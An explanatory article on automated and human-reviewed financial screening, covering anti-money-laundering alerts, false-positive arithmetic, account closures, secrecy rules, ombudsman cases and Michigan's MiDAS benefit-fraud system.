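# Automated and human-reviewed decisions in financial screening: who answers when nobody reviews the outcome

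## What does financial screening decide, and where can a person stand in the process?

Financial screening checks people, accounts or payments for signs of fraud, money laundering, sanctions breaches, overclaiming or inability to repay. Banks, payment firms, lenders, work platforms and benefit agencies do most of their screening with software, because they handle far more payments and claims than their staff could read. The software applies a rule or a statistical model to what the institution knows about a person, and raises an alert when the person or payment matches the rule or scores above a threshold. An alert may lead to nothing, or to a delayed payment, a refused loan, a frozen account, a stopped benefit or a confidential report to the authorities.

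Regulators, firms and campaigners disagree about whether a person should have to review screening outcomes. Some see review as the main protection for people the software wrongly flags. Others reply that reviewers are slow and inconsistent, and that they can be bribed to clear customers. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the steps between the data and the outcome, since a person can be involved in one step but not the next.

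### The main kinds of screening

Transaction monitoring looks for account activity that suggests money laundering, the passing of criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide where they came from. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes three ways banks do this. The FFIEC is the council through which US banking supervisors coordinate, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-money-laundering law. In the simplest method, staff read a list of transactions above a certain dollar amount. Rule-based systems apply several overlapping rules, for example one set for all retail customers and a tighter set for those with direct deposits. Adaptive systems, which the manual calls "intelligent", compare a customer's activity with that customer's own history or with a group of similar customers.

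Sanctions name matching is a narrower problem. Governments publish lists of people, companies and ships that firms may not deal with, and software compares those lists with the names of customers and payees. One Arabic or Russian name can have several Latin spellings, so the software has to accept near matches. A looser setting catches more disguised names but also flags more innocent people with similar names. A reviewer then has to decide whether the two records describe the same person, and a date of birth is often enough to tell.

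Firms score payments for fraud before completing them. A model uses details such as the amount, the payee, the device and the customer's habits to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and the firm blocks or delays payments with high scores. The account holder is often the likely victim rather than the suspect, though firms also score the accounts that receive the money.

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay. Applicants with low scores are not accused of anything, but they can be refused all the same. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, notes that credit scores may come from machine-learning techniques such as decision trees, which sort people through a series of learned yes-or-no splits. Mistaken refusals are unusually hard to detect, because an applicant who is turned away has no loan and so no repayment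 record that could prove the lender wrong.

In data matching for benefit fraud, an agency compares a person's claim with payroll, tax, bank or other benefit data and looks for contradictions, such as undeclared earnings. A contradiction may come from fraud, an honest mistake, or the databases themselves, for example when one records monthly income and the other annual income.

### One customer, from data to complaint

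Suppose a school secretary in the United States has an account she normally uses for her salary and household bills. Her father dies and his estate pays $180,000 into the account. Over the next two weeks she makes three legitimate cash withdrawals of $9,000 each to pay a builder.

The process begins when monitoring software reads deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions directly from the bank's main processing system. No person takes part at this stage. Bank staff may have recorded the customer's occupation and expected activity years earlier, and that record matters later in the process.

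Next the software applies its rules or model. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. The FFIEC's example filters include one for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another for small cash transactions that add up to a substantial sum, such as $30,000 over 15 days. The secretary's withdrawals fall within the first filter's range. An adaptive system could instead flag her because the estate's payment looks nothing like her account history.

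Managers influence this step in advance by setting thresholds that apply to every customer, without looking at any individual case. The FFIEC expects the compliance officer or senior management to approve changes, and independent reviewers to check that the system works. The FFIEC describes a bank whose cash filter responds only to daily totals above $10,000 and therefore misses structuring. If that bank lowers the threshold, it will flag more launderers, but also more customers who are only paying a builder.

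The software then raises an alert, again without human involvement. A person can also start the process. A cashier may find the withdrawals odd and refer them, or a police inquiry may prompt the bank to look at an account.

Triage, the sorting of alerts into those worth investigating and those to close, is the point at which a person would first consider the secretary as an individual. The FFIEC expects banks to assign enough experienced staff to this work and to give them access to account records, customer files and outside sources such as media searches. An analyst who opens her file sees a payment from an estate and probably closes the alert. The FFIEC names inheritances, gifts and property sales as legitimate events that can set off a monitoring system. But a bank can also use software to rank alerts or close those with low scores, and the ICO lists triage among the roles that AI systems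 can fill. A person may then never see the alerts that the software closed, and may see the others only in the order the software ranked them.

If the analyst is not satisfied, the case goes to a person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report from a firm to the authorities about possible crime. For transactions totalling $5,000 or more, it is enough that the bank has reason to suspect laundering, or that the activity is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. Banks do not have to confirm that a crime took place, which is law enforcement's job. The FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process, not on whether each decision was right. Of all the steps in the process, this is the one where US supervisors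 most plainly assume that a human decides.

The bank must file within 30 days, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when someone has carried out an appropriate review and concluded that the activity is suspicious, not when the software flags the transaction, so the timing rule distinguishes an alert from a suspicion.

A report does not freeze or close an account. The bank decides that separately, by its own standards, even when a law enforcement agency has asked it to keep the account open. For customers whom a bank reports repeatedly, the FFIEC's manual provides for review by senior management and legal staff and for written criteria on closing accounts. Later guidance from US agencies, issued in January 2021 and October 2025, takes precedence over the manual on keeping a customer after a report and on documenting a decision not to report. Closing an account because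 of risk, or refusing to open one, is usually called de-banking.

The consequence can also come before any analyst has opened a file. The bank's payment-fraud system might block the secretary's third withdrawal within seconds, and a person would be involved only afterwards, to decide whether to lift the block.

Finally, she complains. Someone will probably answer the telephone but can tell her little, because no bank employee may tell her whether the bank has reported her, even if it has not. Outsiders also have trouble establishing whether anybody reviewed a case. *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, by the Berlin-based research group AlgorithmWatch, describes Atilio Andrade, who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia and whose bank blocked the accounts he used for it. The bank denied using artificial intelligence to enforce closures. When reporters produced compliance documents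 that described automated detection, the bank replied that algorithms did play a part but that a person always had the final say. The reporters could not confirm whether an algorithm or a person had blocked Andrade's accounts.

### Three degrees of human involvement

The secretary's case gives concrete meaning to terms that writers on automation often use loosely. A freeze on her account, for example, is a single decision.

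With a human in the loop, the software recommends freezing an account, but the freeze takes effect only if an analyst approves it. The customer can use the account normally while the alert waits in a queue. An analyst's decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override.

With a human on the loop, the software freezes the account by itself. An analyst watches the freezes as they happen, or reviews a list of them each morning, and can reverse any that look wrong. The secretary loses access to her money at once and may get it back in an hour or in a week, depending on how many freezes the analyst has to check.

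A solely automated decision takes effect with no real human involvement. For example, software freezes an account and nobody reviews the freeze, unless perhaps the customer complains. European data protection law restricts such decisions. The ICO, the UK regulator, has drafted guidance on the UK's version of these rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which defines them by the absence of "meaningful human involvement". Elsewhere in its guidance, the ICO gives an automated freeze on a bank account over possible fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant enough for the rules to apply.

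These labels describe individual decisions, not whole systems. One bank may have a human in the loop for reports to the authorities, a human on the loop for frozen accounts, and nobody for blocked card payments, and the secretary could meet all three in a month. It also matters which step counts as the decision. The ICO treats working out a person's risk as profiling, and setting an insurance premium on that basis without meaningful human involvement as automated decision-making. Employing people to design a scoring model therefore does not put a human in the loop for the freezes that follow from its scores.

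Some decisions are hard to classify as automated or human-reviewed. An analyst who approves every recommended freeze after a few seconds' glance is formally part of the process, but the outcomes would be the same without them. Whether this counts as human involvement is a legal question, while finding out how often reviewers catch errors requires data. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

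### Why most alerts can be wrong when the system is good

Much of the case for review rests on the fact that the people a screening system looks for are rare. The system can therefore be right about nearly everybody and still have very low precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. The other alerts are false positives, about people who have done nothing wrong, like the secretary.

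Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system catches 95% of the launderers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Both rates are invented.

| | Launder money | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 20,930, or about 4.5%. For each launderer it flags, the system flags 21 innocent customers. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who launder money, *c* the share of launderers whom the system catches and *f* the share of innocent customers whom it wrongly flags, then

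precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The term (1 − *p*)*f* dominates when *p* is small. Catching every launderer would raise precision only to about 4.8%, while cutting the share of honest customers wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. If laundering were ten times as common and the system unchanged, precision would be about 32%, so a model that works well at one bank may perform badly at another where a larger share of customers are honest.

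An alert raises the probability that a customer launders money from 0.1% to 4.5%, which is a good reason to review the account but not to close it. Vendors like to quote overall accuracy, which doesn't show this. The system classifies 98% of customers correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify about 99.9% correctly.

If the bank acts on the alerts in the table without review, 19,980 innocent people bear whatever the alert triggers. If it reviews them, someone has to check 20,930 files to find 950 launderers. At half an hour a file, that takes more than 10,000 hours, most of them spent confirming that nothing is wrong. If good reviewers clear nine in ten of the innocent customers and mistakenly clear one in ten launderers, 1,998 innocent customers and 855 launderers are left, so seven in ten of those who face a consequence after review are still innocent.

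Real banks cannot fill in the table with any confidence. They can follow up alerts, but they don't see the launderers they miss, so nobody knows the true share of launderers or the true catch rate. The number of correct alerts is also uncertain, because a bank is not obliged to find out whether a crime occurred. It can readily count how many alerts led to a report, but a report records only a suspicion.

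### How much of this is automatic now

The best recent figures for finance come from the UK. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published the fourth edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the headline results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that the mix of respondents and the scope of the survey have changed.

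A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. About 80% have deployed agents, and the same share use them for decision support, in which a person still makes the choice. In an overlapping group of 46%, agents carry out actions within predefined rules. In 22% of firms, agents need human approval for some actions but not others. Only 2% have broadly autonomous agents, which start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expect to use agents for the tasks that matter most to customers, such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

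The 2% is a share of firms, so it doesn't measure how many screening decisions go unreviewed. A firm with one autonomous agent may use it to write code. The figure also leaves out older technology, such as a fixed rule that blocks a card after three foreign payments without an AI agent or human review.

The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* came closer to measuring decisions because it asked about individual uses of AI. It found that 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to leave critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Fully autonomous decision-making made up 2% of uses. A third of the 118 responding firms used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to within three years. The 2% figure in the 2026 edition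 measures something different, so the match does not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

Banks still rely on many human reviewers. Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer of the French bank La Banque Postale, told AlgorithmWatch that between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris alone assess compliance alerts for banks. The number is one executive's estimate, and Sudre was defending the system, but it fits with banks needing many analysts if most alerts are false and a person must look at each.

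Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that would present systemic risk. The letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, adds that the risks are likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more of this technology. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on AI agents in payments, where a decision to block or release money can take effect before anyone has time to read it.

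## Why do banks automate these decisions, and what happens to a customer who is wrongly flagged?

An instant payment arrives within seconds, and the recipient can spend it the same day. In February 2026, a New Zealand customer whom the banking ombudsman calls Howard received NZ$300. Another bank later warned his bank that the money came from a scam. Before staff could contact Howard, the money had been withdrawn as cash or spent at supermarkets and on online services, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank lacked sufficient evidence to report customer as complicit in scam* (2026).

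Banks automate screening partly because no analyst could read payments fast enough to prevent losses like this one. The victim of that scam was as innocent as a customer whom software wrongly flags, so a fair comparison has to count the harm to both.

### Speed, volume, cost and consistency

Recovering stolen money is much harder than stopping it before it leaves the victim's bank. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, runs a programme that works with police and foreign governments to freeze stolen funds after they have left. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the programme that year. Its partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million, about a quarter of the total, went back to victims. These cases are unusual, since many involve business payments sent abroad, but they show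 how much can be lost even when governments cooperate.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, makes the case for automation in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). It reports that transactions on Hong Kong's instant payment system more than tripled in four years, and that one global bank monitors over a billion transactions a month. If that bank's software flagged one transaction in 10,000, it would raise more than 100,000 alerts a month, enough to occupy more than 300 full-time analysts at half an hour per alert. Staff could not read the other 99.99% of transactions, so the bank can only choose how much to review after the software has sorted them.

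UK figures show how the cost of review grows with the number of suspicions. When bank employees suspect a customer, they send an internal report to the firm's nominated officer, who decides whether to pass it to the National Crime Agency (NCA). According to FCA data for banks and building societies, internal reports rose by 82%, from 924,014 in 2019/20 to 1,684,712 in 2024/25. Staff in financial crime roles increased almost as fast, by 78%, from about 11,300 to 20,000. In 2024/25 the banks sent the NCA 620,872 reports, or 37 for every 100 internal ones. The difference is a rough official measure of how much people filter out late in the process, though the data do not show how many of the internal reports began with software.

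Banks spend most of their screening work on innocent customers. HSBC has acknowledged that the usual industry approach produces a high number of false alerts. The trade publication Process Excellence Network reports in *How HSBC turned its biggest compliance headache into an AI success story* that 90% to 95% of traditional laundering alerts turn out to be innocent. Better software can reduce the number of false alerts. The global bank in the HKMA's study replaced fixed rules with a machine-learning system and reported 60% fewer false positives, two to four times as much suspicious activity detected, and investigations that took about half as long. *HSBC's GSNA* (2026), an award sheet from the consultancy Celent, gives HSBC's own figures for another screening platform, which cut false positives by at least 30% and time spent on manual review by 40%.

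The banks reported these results themselves, and the HKMA published its case studies to encourage adoption. Even if the results are accurate, most alerts would still be false. Suppose 95 of 100 traditional alerts concern innocent people. A 60% cut would leave 38 false alerts, while the number of correct alerts would rise from five to between 10 and 20. Between 66% and 79% of the remaining alerts would then be false, although the customers spared an investigation would benefit greatly.

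Another argument for automation is consistency. Two analysts can look at the same withdrawals and disagree, and US examiners accept that the decision to report is subjective. Software with fixed settings gives identical activity the same score. The law firm Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering* summarises an HKMA review of how banks monitor wealthy customers, which found that the monitoring systems had generated adequate alerts but banks had closed some of them without sufficient justification. With automation, however, a badly chosen threshold or a wrong entry in a customer's file produces the same error every time, for everyone it affects.

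Slow review also hurts innocent people. If software blocks a payment and only an analyst can release it, the customer's wait depends on the queue, and queues grow faster than banks can hire. FF News reported that when HSBC bought software to resolve alerts, its head of compliance services cited growing alert volumes and "unpredictable spikes driven by global volatility." If a system correctly clears a false alert in seconds, the school secretary can pay her builder that afternoon.

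The HKMA adds that precise scoring can keep whole groups of customers in the banking system. A bank that cannot tell risky money-transfer businesses from safe ones may refuse them all, a practice known as de-risking. If software can tell them apart, the bank has less reason to turn away the safe ones. This argument holds only if the score reflects what the customer does and the bank prefers to keep customers whose risk it can measure.

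### What AI agents now do in investigations

Most of the agents banks have deployed prepare the file and leave the decision to someone else. In June 2026 the HKMA found that banks in Hong Kong were using AI to summarise cases, triage alerts, draft the narrative part of reports and speed up workflows. A few said their tools also supported decisions, and fewer still ran autonomous analytical agents in their core detection systems. The regulator wants agents to search for links between accounts and challenge investigators' assumptions, while people set the thresholds and make the judgments.

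FNBO, a bank based in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time it needs to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). One regional bank in the HKMA's study has agents that write reports on the source of a customer's wealth, and it has tested another that writes investigation reports. In June, HSBC (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud that gives it access to Google's agents. Financial crime risk management is among the areas the partnership will develop.

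Adoption is likely to spread quickly. In November 2025 the HKMA reported that more than 30% of 48 institutions that had studied AI for transaction monitoring already used it, and it expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months, according to Timothy Loh. *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Raymond Chan, the HKMA official in charge of anti-money-laundering work, told a 2026 conference that AI applications now sometimes make decisions as well as assisting.

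Banks automate these decisions most clearly when somebody applies for an account. One large bank in Hong Kong built an engine that scores each new business customer in real time and returns one of three results: pass, reject or review. Only applications marked for review go to a person. A digital bank there compares applicants' photographs with a library of suspicious faces and backgrounds. In one instance, it linked more than 200 accounts through a similar moving vehicle, similar furniture or several phones in the customer's hands. The bank's early models were only 65% to 70% accurate, and staff improved them by marking the suspicious part of each picture. The time needed to search a million images fell from at least five days to between one and three seconds. Later transaction alerts fell by 25% because the bank had kept out suspected mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money.

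The same large bank also used machine learning to find mules among its existing customers. The model rated 42% of customers as high risk whom the old rules had rated as medium. The bank escalated 70% of these for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% on grounds of financial crime. The HKMA presents the outcome as a success, and it may be one. But closing an account shows that the bank lost confidence in a customer, not that the customer was a mule, so a bank that measures its model by closures will count wrongly closed accounts as correct detections.

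### Why banks err towards closing accounts

A bank that misses money launderers can face a large penalty. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three firms, including TD Bank. In the UK, the FCA fined Barclays £42 million for anti-money-laundering failures. Wrongly flagging an innocent customer can cost a bank much less. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the UK consumer organisation Which?, describes a customer who received £100 from a bank that had unfairly recorded him as a fraudster.

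A simple calculation shows where this leads. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged customer launders money, *L* what the bank expects to lose if it keeps a launderer, and *C* what it loses by closing an innocent customer's account. Closing costs the bank less than keeping whenever (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pL*, which means whenever

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *C* is £500 in lost profit and compensation, and *L* is £50,000. Closing an account then saves the bank money on average once the chance of laundering passes 1%. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, each alert had a 4.5% chance of being correct. If that bank had to either keep or close all flagged accounts and counted only its own costs, it would close them all, although 21 in every 22 belonged to innocent people.

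Reviewing the alerts can be cheaper than either. If reviewers misjudge one customer in ten, innocent or not, as in the same example, and charge £20 a review, the bank's total cost is about £295 an alert, mostly from launderers the reviewers let through. Closing every flagged account costs about £477 an alert. But review saves the bank less as the cost of missing a launderer rises, and above about £90,000 per missed launderer, closing every flagged account without review is cheaper. These figures leave out the customer's own losses, such as unpaid rent or a failed business.

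All these amounts are invented, and regulators fine banks for weak systems rather than a set amount for each launderer. The same imbalance can still affect individual employees. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that bank investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they fear being held responsible if a laundering case emerges later. Jeremy Asher, a solicitor who specialises in overturning fraud records, expected banks to become even stricter under a UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, which Parliament was then considering. In *Innocent people losing bank accounts thanks to AI, lawyer warns* (McKeon, 2023), he said that unless banks were completely sure of a customer, "they are going to walk away from you."

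Closures have risen, which fits this explanation. According to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), retail and wholesale banks reported ending 453,230 customer relationships in 2024/25 mainly because of financial crime. They reported 45,091 in 2016/17, but the FCA warns that firms were still setting up their reporting that year, so the tenfold rise that newspapers quote is unreliable. The rise since 2017/18 is about sixfold. Including building societies, the total for 2024/25 was 473,556, and firms refused another 1,076,895 customers for the same reason.

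The closure data do not separate criminals from customers whom banks misjudged. The number of mules and fraudsters has also grown, and 35 firms removed 222,173 customers as money mules in the latest year the FCA has reported. *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes UK Finance, the banks' trade body, as saying that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation". Closures come to about 24 a year for each employee in a financial crime role, so a person could have reviewed every one, but this does not show whether that person had any reason to decide in the customer's favour.

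### What a bank may tell the customer

Customers could correct many mistakes if they knew what the bank suspected, but the school secretary's bank could not tell her whether it had reported her. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four banking regulators also signed, explains that such disclosures are banned because they could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports.

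The ban covers the report, but a bank may still discuss the underlying facts. FinCEN and the regulators confirm that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, ask about its purpose or the source of the money, and tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists. The secretary's bank could therefore ask why she withdrew $9,000 three times and accept the builder's invoice as an answer. FinCEN and the regulators issued the statement because people who responded to a 2025 consultation on payment fraud had asked them to clarify what banks could say. The statement changes no rules, and lawyers at Sidley point out that it does not require a bank to give any particular explanation.

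Under the UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, staff at regulated firms commit an offence, known as tipping off, if they reveal a report and doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, according to The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*. Employees face no comparable penalty for explaining too little, so those unsure what they may disclose have a strong reason to say nothing, even about things the law allows them to discuss.

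Secrecy is hardest on the customer when the bank also has to hold the money. A UK bank that suspects funds are criminal cannot safely move them, so it asks the NCA for consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it does, the bank must wait up to 31 more calendar days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order. The High Court described this process in *Squirrell Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc*, a 2005 case about a company whose bank had frozen its account and could not explain why. The law firm Brett Wilson gives the example of a customer who receives legitimate money from Nigeria and cannot use the account for up to 40 days, without being told why. Since 2017 investigators have been able to get this period extended. Banks made 32,821 requests for consent in 2024/25, about one for every 19 reports they sent to the NCA.

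Staff cannot explain the wait while it lasts. The Gambling Commission, whose guidance for casinos applies the same law, tells operators they cannot inform a customer that a transaction is on hold because of a report. Faster software would not shorten this part of the delay, because the bank is waiting for the NCA. It could only spare the delay for customers whose money the bank had no good reason to suspect.

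Some secrecy is unrelated to reports to the authorities. Timothy Loh notes that banks in Hong Kong that share information about a customer with one another must avoid confirming this when the customer complains. The UK Treasury found in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations* (2025) that customers were unlikely to understand why a bank had ended their contract. The UK now requires banks to give specific reasons for closing accounts under newer contracts, with exceptions where the bank suspects serious crime.

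### Atilio Andrade and Koffi Agodjro

AlgorithmWatch and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) spent six months investigating how automated screening leads to closed accounts, and released the results in January 2025 as the podcast *False Positives*. The cases of two customers show how little an outsider can learn about the screening.

Andrade, the Ecuadorian owner of the money-transfer business in Valencia, moved to a second bank after the first blocked his accounts, but the new bank froze them almost at once. After months of inquiries he learned that it had mislabelled his money transfers as currency exchange. An expert told the reporters that banks consider currency exchange high-risk and that the label may have triggered the screening system and led to repeated freezes. Andrade fought for two years.

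If the expert is right, the software may have worked as designed, and the fault lay in the customer record, which a person or another program may have filled in. An analyst reviewing the alert would have seen a currency exchange business behaving like one, and could have caught the error only by asking what Andrade did for a living.

Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was serving as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he learned that the bank had closed his mosque's account without explanation. The French interior ministry told him his case was not isolated, and AlgorithmWatch reports that Muslim groups have had to open accounts at one bank after another to keep their funds from being frozen. This pattern could come from a risk score, staff prejudice, or managers avoiding a whole category of customer. The published evidence doesn't show which, because the banks would not explain their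 decisions.

After its initial denial, Andrade's first bank gave the assurance that a person had the final say. Jacques Sudre, the La Banque Postale executive who estimated the number of alert reviewers in Paris, argues that these reviewers protect customers and keep errors low. His estimate makes it plausible that somebody looked at the two cases, but it reveals little about what that person could find out or change.

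Two well-documented cases and testimony from insiders cannot establish how common errors like these are, though AlgorithmWatch concludes that they are very common. People with bad experiences are also the most likely to talk to reporters. The investigation has stronger evidence about what happens after an error. Customers did not know why they had lost their accounts or how to appeal, and insiders said that banks often cannot correct an algorithm's mistake and have little interest in trying. In the European Union, a customer can ask the central bank to make a bank open an account, but its services are restricted. For example, it has no overdraft.

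### What an ombudsman can put right

Ombudsmen settle disputes between banks and customers out of court. Recent New Zealand decisions show that an innocent customer can lose such a dispute, because the ombudsman asks whether the bank had reasonable grounds and followed a fair process.

*Bank entitled to close customer’s accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2026) describes a customer, Bianca, who received NZ$1,756 from an overseas company where a business colleague worked. She had three accounts and had not yet used any of them. The company reported that it had been deceived into paying. Bianca helped the bank return the money, but the bank still closed all three accounts. The ombudsman accepted that she had done nothing wrong but rejected her complaint, because the bank had given her notice, had considered her response, and was free to close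 the accounts rather than give her a warning.

The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026) describes another complaint that failed. James had sold an identification card for NZ$50, and the buyer complained to the bank and asked for a refund. James sent screenshots of their emails and argued that the buyer had changed his mind. The bank replied that it could not verify the information it needed, and closed the account. James asked for NZ$10,000, saying the freeze and closure had disrupted his benefit payments, caused him hardship and made it difficult to bank elsewhere. The ombudsman found that the bank had acted fairly and had allowed him reasonable time.

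Howard, whose NZ$300 had gone before the bank could act, got a better outcome because his bank had rushed its decision. He had lent a payment card to his son, and he blocked it when a second payment arrived. When the bank asked about the money, he replied the same day and promised screenshots of his son's messages. The next day the bank told him it was closing his accounts, and it reported him to an industry fraud database as a knowing participant. The ombudsman found that the bank had no firm evidence for this and had not given him a fair chance to reply. It recommended an apology, a corrected report and NZ$500. It did not recommend reopening the accounts, because a fair process would probably also have led to their closure.

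Each of these cases began with a warning from another bank, from the sender or from the buyer, and each customer corresponded with the bank before it closed the account. The cases show that contact with bank staff gives an innocent customer limited protection when the contract lets the bank close an account on reasonable suspicion, but they are not evidence against algorithms.

Lipson found the same pattern in the UK. When the Financial Ombudsman Service upholds a complaint about a closure, the customer typically receives compensation and an apology, but the account very rarely reopens. In 2022/23 the service received at least 1,389 complaints about closed current accounts and upheld 25%. A 2024 newspaper report carried by Today in the Markets gave higher figures on a broader measure, with almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024 and 36% of rulings in the customer's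 favour. Banks ended 408,218 relationships over financial crime in that period, so fewer than one in a hundred of those customers can have complained to the ombudsman. The uphold rate is therefore a poor measure of how often banks are wrong, because most people who lose an account never take the decision to the ombudsman.

Complaining is also slow, while a bank that suspects fraud may close an account with only days' notice. A UK bank has eight weeks to respond to a complaint before the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service reports that, of the cases it closed in April to June 2026 across all products, 51% were closed within three months of starting an investigation.

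The lasting damage often comes from a record that the bank shares with other firms. Cifas, a fraud-prevention body whose members include hundreds of banks, insurers, lenders and telecoms companies, keeps a database of suspected fraudsters. An entry, called a marker, can last six years, and the bank does not have to tell the customer. Many people find out only when other firms refuse them. In one case Lipson found, the ombudsman accepted that the bank could close the account but ordered it to remove the marker, because nothing showed that the customer had knowingly helped a fraudster. Tim Thomas, a lawyer who represents customers with markers, took two years to get one client's marker removed. He also reported frequent trouble for Nigerian clients "of impeccable standing", whose legitimate funds reach Britain through informal networks of acquaintances because sterling is hard to obtain.

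Cifas replied that the ombudsman overturns very few cases compared with the 409,000 that Cifas members recorded in 2022. It also told McKeon that a marker should prompt a firm to investigate, and that strict rules govern the use of markers in automated systems. In Asher's experience, many firms' application systems refuse anyone with a marker, and nobody checks the reason for it. If so, one bank's suspicion, which a person may have reviewed, leads to automatic refusals at those firms.

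## What has happened when software decided and nobody checked?

In the New Zealand ombudsman cases, bank staff at least corresponded with customers before closing their accounts, but some public agencies acted without that step. Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Australia used a faulty formula to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants. The UK tax authority stopped child benefit for thousands of families who still lived in the country, after travel records suggested they had left. Software at the British bank Starling had the opposite fault and could miss people it should have flagged, because for more than five years it compared customers with only about 1% of the people on the UK's sanctions list.

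Auditors, regulators or a public inquiry examined each of these systems, which is why much more is known about them than about a private bank's account closures. But they were examined because something had gone wrong, so the four cases can't show how often automated screening fails.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system, in 2013. It compared what people said when they claimed unemployment benefits with what employers said they had paid them. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software could also declare a claimant guilty of fraud and set the penalty without an employee looking at the case.

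Many of the accusations arose because employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. The agency spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 by early February and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week until the end of March, so any benefits claimed in that quarter after the job ended looked like fraud.

The software also found people guilty if they didn't answer its messages. The Michigan AFL-CIO, the state's trade union federation, describes the process in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*. The messages went to an obscure online mailbox, often six months or more after the person had gone back to work. The penalty was 400% plus 12% interest, so a worker accused over $1,000 of benefit would face a $4,000 penalty on top of repaying the money. Most people learned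 of the accusation only when the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the number of fraud cases that MiDAS flagged at 53,633. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave a higher final count, with 4,955 cases that claimants had taken through the appeals process and 62,784 that they had left unchallenged. The accusations concerned 49,910 people, some of whom had several cases.

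The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the first stage of the state's own review, in 2016, which covered more than 20,000 decisions that the computer had made alone. The final review, in August 2017, covered all 62,784 unchallenged cases. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it withdrew about 44,000 accusations, or 70%.

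When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed a fraud finding, it no longer alleged fraud, but the claimant had not necessarily been entitled to all the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received too much but had not intended to deceive anyone. Its earlier figures make that hard to confirm. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals made by that May. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often would not do. Without one, nobody could tell whether the claimant had been overpaid.

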